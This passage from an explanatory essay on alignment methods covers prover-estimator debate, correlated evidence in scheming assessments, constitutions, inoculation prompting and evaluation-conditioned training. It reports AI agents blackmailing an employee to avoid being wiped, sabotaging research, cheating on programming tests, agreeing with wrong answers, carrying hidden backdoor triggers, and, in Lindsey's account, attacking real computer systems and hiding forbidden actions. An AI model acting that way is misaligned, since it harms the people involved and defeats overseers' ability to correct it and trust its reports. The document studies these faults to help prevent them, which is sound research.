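*Prover-estimator debate* keeps that advantage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let a critic express doubt without having to point to the flaw. One agent, the *prover*, splits its claim into a few smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely these are to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the probability is too low or too high. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches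 one that a person can judge. In this last round the prover earns

direction × (verdict − estimate)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Earlier rounds have similar payments, which depend on how well the estimator's probabilities at one level fit those at the next.

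Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 90%. If the prover objects that one claim's probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. The prover can't gain from hiding the flaw because it can't locate the flaw either. The estimator can also rate the conclusion as probably false from the start. The prover's opening reward depends on how far this first estimate supports its conclusion, so it loses most of that reward too.

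Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to a low average reward in this way, using only moderately more computing than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims itself and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with factor ρ (rho) if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim is wrong

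for every way in which the errors might occur together. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To lose the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. Three of the researchers later found that a mistake in the original definition of stability had affected the main theorem, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.

The bridge report is much less stable, because a single wrong step ruins it. Splitting it in half gives a ρ of 2, and reaching a single step takes ten splits. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/2^11, or 1/2,048. The computing needed to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that reward grows with the square of 2,048, about four million, so checking all 1,024 steps would take less computing.

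When every available way of splitting an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even if its conclusion is true. This is safer than accepting a false conclusion, and it gives an honest prover a reason to look for a more stable argument. For example, the bridge report could include load tests that support the conclusion without relying on the strength of the steel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend precisely on many rough judgements. But a true conclusion may have no more stable argument, and in that case debate can't help people recognise it.

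The theorem is about the best strategies available, and developers would still have to train agents that find them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else would have to be true before people could rely on debate to show that an AI research agent is safe. The agent must have become good at debating, and debating well must imply being mostly honest. The agent must also stay honest while people are using it, and the setting must be one that can tolerate some errors.

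### Parts that still need contested judgement

The bridge debate ended with a number on a certificate, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that many questions in safety research don't end in anything so definite. For example, assessing whether a new agent is scheming involves deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about that agent. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong verdict could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. The 2018 proposals assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part.

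According to the paper, splitting a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and how often this is true of safety research is an open question. But making each part easier to judge may not be enough. Suppose a reviewer judges whole reports correctly 60% of the time. If a report has ten essential parts and the reviewer judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten verdicts are correct only about 35% of the time. The reviewer would need to be right about 95% of the time on each part to match the original 60%.

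### Ten reports that rest on one assumption

Even if people judge every part correctly, they can make mistakes when they combine the parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a hypothetical example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Together the papers are very strong evidence if they are independent, but they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

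Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading any reports, developers think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. A report always clears a harmless agent, and it also clears a scheming one 10% of the time. If ten independent reports all clear the agent, the chance that they would do so for a scheming agent is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is scheming is then

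(0.2 × 0.1^10) / (0.2 × 0.1^10 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 40 billion

Now suppose that all ten reports rely on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, every report clears the agent whatever the agent is like. If it is true, each report independently misses a scheming agent about 5.3% of the time. A single report still has a miss rate of 10%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10, so nobody could detect the difference by examining one report. But all ten reports now miss a scheming agent about 5% of the time, and the probability of scheming is

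(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

| Reports that clear the agent | Probability of scheming if the reports are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

When the reports share an assumption, the last eight add almost nothing, and a hundred more wouldn't either. Someone who treated the reports as independent would be wrong by a factor of about 500 million, even though each report is as reliable as stated. The developers would learn far more from one study that tested the assumption.

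Barnes and Christiano ran into a small version of this problem in their debates, and they required each answer to take the earlier answers as given. Here, a judge would ask how likely the second report is to miss a scheming agent if the first has missed it, and the answer is 53%, not 10%. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can similarly give probabilities for combinations of claims. But the amount of computation the theorem allows the estimator then includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims, so the method suits only a few claims at a time.

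These repairs also require someone to know about the shared assumption. Developers can easily see that two papers use the same measuring technique, but other links are harder to see. AI agents that share training data may make the same mistakes, and so may the people who review their work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The links can also change suddenly, for example if every paper assumed that an agent couldn't interfere with its own training and a new agent can.

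The developers could have an agent select a few key papers, which would leave fewer links to work out, but they would then have to trust the agent's selection. The paper also suggests replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and developers would reward studies that helped it predict them accurately. People would have much less to read. But if the ten reports share a false assumption, an agent that reads a study repeating the assumption will predict their conclusions very well.

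## Stating principles and describing flawed feedback

Splitting up a task makes people's verdicts easier to reach, but each verdict still records only which answer won, not why. Developers can add some of the missing information by writing down the principles that good answers follow and training a model to apply them, or by telling the model what is wrong with the feedback it is learning from. For the reviewer who forgets about leap years, the first approach might use the principle "report every fault you find". The second might add a note to each training prompt that this reviewer passes programs that fail on 29 February.

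### How a written specification enters training

A *constitution* or *model specification* is a document that sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic's early assistants had no such document. According to the online essay *How to specify an alignment target*, the company wanted a helpful and harmless model and had crowd workers rate replies for both qualities, so in practice the ratings defined the two words.

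In *constitutional AI*, the method that followed, developers use a document of written principles at two stages of training. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, then revises its answers to fit the principles. The revised answers become demonstrations. In the second, a model uses the principles to rank pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on these rankings together with human rankings of helpfulness. Some of the original principles came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI uses its Model Spec in training in a similar way.

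The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is longer and more discursive. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. Anthropic's announcement says that the document gives reasons for these values, and that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Anthropic may issue narrower guidelines, for instance on medical advice. It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

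Developers can also have a language model write articles and stories that discuss or illustrate the constitution, then train the new model to predict them, as it predicted web pages in its first stage of training. A third option is to attach reasons to ordinary demonstrations, so that the model learns to explain the right action as well as take it.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a fault they had found in Claude 4 models. Their tests give an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one fictional case, the agent learns from emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other cases offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

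The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts and had a language model remove any in which the agent misbehaved. For a second set, they added an instruction telling the agent, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, then deleted the instruction before training. The agent behaved well in this set too, but it discussed its ethical obligations more. In a third set, a user faced the dilemma and wanted advice.

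| Training data added | Size in tokens (words and word pieces) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

The small gain in the second row fits the earlier argument that correct examples can be consistent with several rules. A set of refusals is consistent with both "don't take this kind of bait" and "don't coerce people". When the model also has to predict an explanation about coercion, the second rule accounts for more of the text. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, though, because the added instruction could have changed the transcripts in other ways, such as making the agent more deferential.

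Filtering also disappointed researchers at Google DeepMind. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a Gemini model that sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same kind of test and was confused about dates. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the training answers removed both faults, but dropping the prompts did not. Behaviour can evidently pass from the model that writes the answers to the model trained on them, even when no remaining example obviously shows it. In Anthropic's experiment, the temporary instruction may have worked partly because it changed how the model that wrote the answers behaved.

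The advice data is the more interesting success because giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. To create the data, Claude drafted a user's question based on one section of the constitution, improved the question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with that section in view. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training.

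### Documents and stories about good conduct

Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap caused the original fault, because an agent in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had learned from the web, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

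If that is the cause, changing the model's expectations about AI should help even when the new texts never mention blackmail. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave admirably, often in ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This model had much less other training than Sonnet 4, so these figures aren't comparable with the 22% above. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted when the researchers continued training with reinforcement learning.

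Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than the same content rewritten as questions and answers. But a model can learn what the constitution contains without acting on it. After this training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

### How far the training carries over

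A good score on a test can be misleading if the training resembled the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include those dilemmas. By contrast, a model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on at least ten times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test.

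In December 2026, seven months after this study, Lindsey gave a less favourable account on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly. According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

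The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training data carry over to a particular set of distant tests, but several other kinds they tried did not. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and warned that the methods might become less effective as models improve. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the models in the later incidents had presumably been trained with them. For current systems, Lindsey's broader judgement should carry more weight than a near-perfect score on the blackmail test. The experiments are still good evidence for training on reasons and varied documents rather than on demonstrations alone.

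### Conflicts and gaps in a published specification

Even a model that followed its specification perfectly would need the specification to give a definite answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where OpenAI's Model Spec does not give one. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write user requests that set two values against each other. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph without caveats that promises a company's board that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs.

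Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models. The researchers expected such disagreement to indicate problems in the specification, because unclear guidance leaves more room for models to respond differently.

To check this, they gave the full Model Spec to three AI graders, who judged answers from five OpenAI models by majority vote. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests on which these models disagreed most and on 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer would pass. Some of the failures involved contradictory principles. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose, helping went against the safety rules, but refusing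 went against the instruction to "assume best intentions".

Other requests exposed gaps in the specification. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but others only refused. The graders passed all the answers because the specification gave no basis for preferring the more useful ones.

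The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these percentages don't show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. Developers can also resolve a conflict once they know about it, by adding an example or ranking the principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that until they do, annotators and training algorithms determine how it is resolved.

### Applying a principle to each case

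One objection to written principles is that they don't solve the problem of supervision, because someone still has to decide whether each answer follows them. People who can't judge an answer may also be unable to judge whether it follows a principle.

The AI graders' disagreements show how much room the principles leave for interpretation. The graders had the same text and answers, but any two agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader passed the curriculum because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness.

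Clearer drafting could reduce these disagreements, but it can't give graders facts they lack. "Report every fault you find" is about as clear as a principle can be, but a grader has to know which faults the system found in order to reward it for following the principle. A grader who also forgets about leap years will accept a report that omits the leap-year fault.

The objection is weaker against documents and stories, because nobody grades the model's answers when it learns from them. Developers rely on the model to apply the principle to cases they never see. This works only if the training carries over to those cases, but it avoids rewarding the model for a grader's mistakes. The advice data did need judgements, but only about conversations, which describe the user's dilemma in full and make an ethical answer fairly easy to recognise. People can also read and argue about a constitution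 much more easily than they can inspect 33,000 sets of rankings.

Principles therefore help most on fuzzy tasks where people have the relevant facts but no agreed standard for judging them, and least when the deciding fact is hidden. Other training can also weaken their effect. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if other training tasks encourage this, and they say that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. If reviewers continue to reward clean reports on faulty payroll programs, they encourage the model to stay silent about the faults, even if it has also been trained on text about honesty.

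### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

If developers know about such a flaw but can't easily correct the feedback, they can change the prompt to match it. Two groups proposed this method, *inoculation prompting*, in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated. Each solution contained the expected result of the one visible test and failed on other inputs. Training on such solutions normally teaches a model to cheat. The researchers added to every training prompt an instruction asking for code that works only on the visible test. When they removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also outperformed the original model, probably because the cheating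 solutions still taught it to write valid code and follow instructions.

The method can also separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still used capital letters.

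The training loss probably explains this. If a model initially gives a cheating solution a probability of 1%, the loss on that example is 4.6, and training changes the model a great deal to make cheating more likely. If the prompt asks for a cheating solution and this raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7, so the model needs to change less, and what it learns is tied to the request. Tan and colleagues describe this as making the behaviour less surprising. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth case, the model didn't follow any of the instructions, so they couldn't use this method to choose between them.

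Small differences in an instruction's wording can matter. In a test with mathematics problems, a model learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made it less likely to accept wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Training the model with instructions to praise the user reduced its later praise but did little to stop it agreeing with wrong answers, so developers have to describe the specific fault they want to prevent.

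Inoculation can leave the behaviour in place and make it dependent on the context. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express malicious views on unrelated subjects, and Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), including harmless ones. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, how closely a prompt's wording matches the training prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. The risk is higher when the prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one the training prompt produced.

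This dependence on context also complicates the evidence. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, an analysis of seven experimental set-ups, argues that a model may tie whatever it learns to the training prompt simply because the test prompt is different. Some of the drop in bad behaviour would then have little to do with naming the fault, and good behaviour could disappear too. Both original groups tried unrelated instructions and found them much less effective, so naming the fault seems to matter, though the size of its effect is less certain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* proposes a stratified version of the method, since the standard one attaches the same prompt to every response.

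Developers can use inoculation together with training that encourages good conduct. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation on two models pre-trained on text selected to give them better expectations about AI. The effect on these models was within 3 percentage points of the effect on an ordinary model.

### Telling the model who is judging

Inoculation is meant to separate a fault from the model's normal behaviour. Developers could instead tell the model how each verdict came about and later ask for behaviour that would satisfy a better judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, by Harris, Corra and colleagues, tests this idea in two small experiments. Each training prompt includes a label describing the evaluator, and when people use the finished model, its prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

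In the first experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on political writing. Every training answer came from one of four editorial viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and was labelled with that viewpoint. After training, the label instead described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. An AI grader then compared how the model answered matched requests from opposite sides of 1,350 political questions.

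In the second, a Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Half the answers were wrong. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for approving it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, from 33% to 100% in training and 0% in the final test.

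| Model | Even-handed on politics | Approved wrong sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

As a control, some models were trained with shuffled labels. Their training included the same kind of extra text, but the labels no longer matched the answers or rewards, and the benefit disappeared. The models trained with correct labels must therefore have learned what the labels meant.

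Correct labels only partly preserved the model's even-handedness on political questions. The original model, given the same request to be unbiased, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. Biased training without labels lowered that figure by 32 points, and correct labels prevented 15 points of the drop. A developer who wanted only even-handedness would do better to skip the training. Labels would be useful when the flawed data also teaches something valuable, but this experiment didn't measure whether it did. The original model did refuse more often. The AI grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, and Harris and colleagues caution that it may have favoured familiar patterns.

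On the addition problems, accuracy and wrong approvals add up to nearly 100%, so the third column seems to give wrong approvals as a share of all the problems. A model that always agreed would then score about 50%, which is close to the original model's score. Labels cut wrong approvals by more than half on average across nine training runs with different random seeds, but the model learned to follow the label in only six of them. In the other three, it never stopped agreeing with users.

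The rewards also made this task easier than the general problem. Approving a wrong answer earned more than rejecting it only when the suggestibility label was above 67%. The reward therefore already favoured truthful responses in about half of the training cases, and the label showed which cases those were. The model had to extend this trend to a label of 0%. Without labels, approving and rejecting a wrong answer both earned 1 point on average, so the reward did not discourage the model from agreeing with users. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a suggestibility level outside the training range, which developers can do only when they have the correct answers.

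### Flaws that nobody knows about

Both methods need a description of the flaw, which the developers in these experiments could write because they had created the flaw. If a company knows that its reviewer forgets about leap years, it can also just tell the reviewer. A description is more useful when the company has thousands of old verdicts and can't afford to redo them.

The description of a flaw doesn't always have to be exact, but developers have to know what kind of flaw they are dealing with. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data with a hidden trigger, an odd string of characters that made it misbehave. They prevented most of the damage with a prompt saying that the assistant is malicious only when "an unusual token" appears, without giving the string. A prompt that called the assistant malicious without mentioning any trigger was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues trained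 a model on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance always went with high ratings. A prompt that wrongly linked high ratings to mentions of food did much worse than one that named ambiance.

Developers may sometimes be able to discover the flaw. When Biddulph and Carroll searched for written instructions that earned a high reward, the winning instructions often included an explicit description of the flaw they exploited. Developers could reuse such a description in a training prompt, but this would work only when the search finds the flaw and produces a description of it.

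Harris and colleagues argue that developers can describe how they give feedback more accurately than they can give the feedback they want. This is plausible for facts about the process. A company might not know which faults its reviewer misses, but it knows that the reviewer spent ten minutes on each program and ran two tests. A model trained on a lot of writing about software could infer that such a reviewer would overlook leap-year errors. Later, the prompt could describe a reviewer with a month to spend and a complete set of tests.

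The model might not take that description seriously, because no such reviewer has judged its work. Harris and colleagues expect it to pay at least some attention, since any information about the evaluator helps it during training, but they are uncertain. Even if the model accepts the description, it may only predict what the better reviewer would conclude, and so miss any fault that no reviewer could detect. To catch such faults, the label would have to describe an evaluator who knows the truth, and the model would have to interpret that description correctly without any training examples. Neither experiment comes close to testing this, because the labels in both named the quality that was wrong with the feedback.
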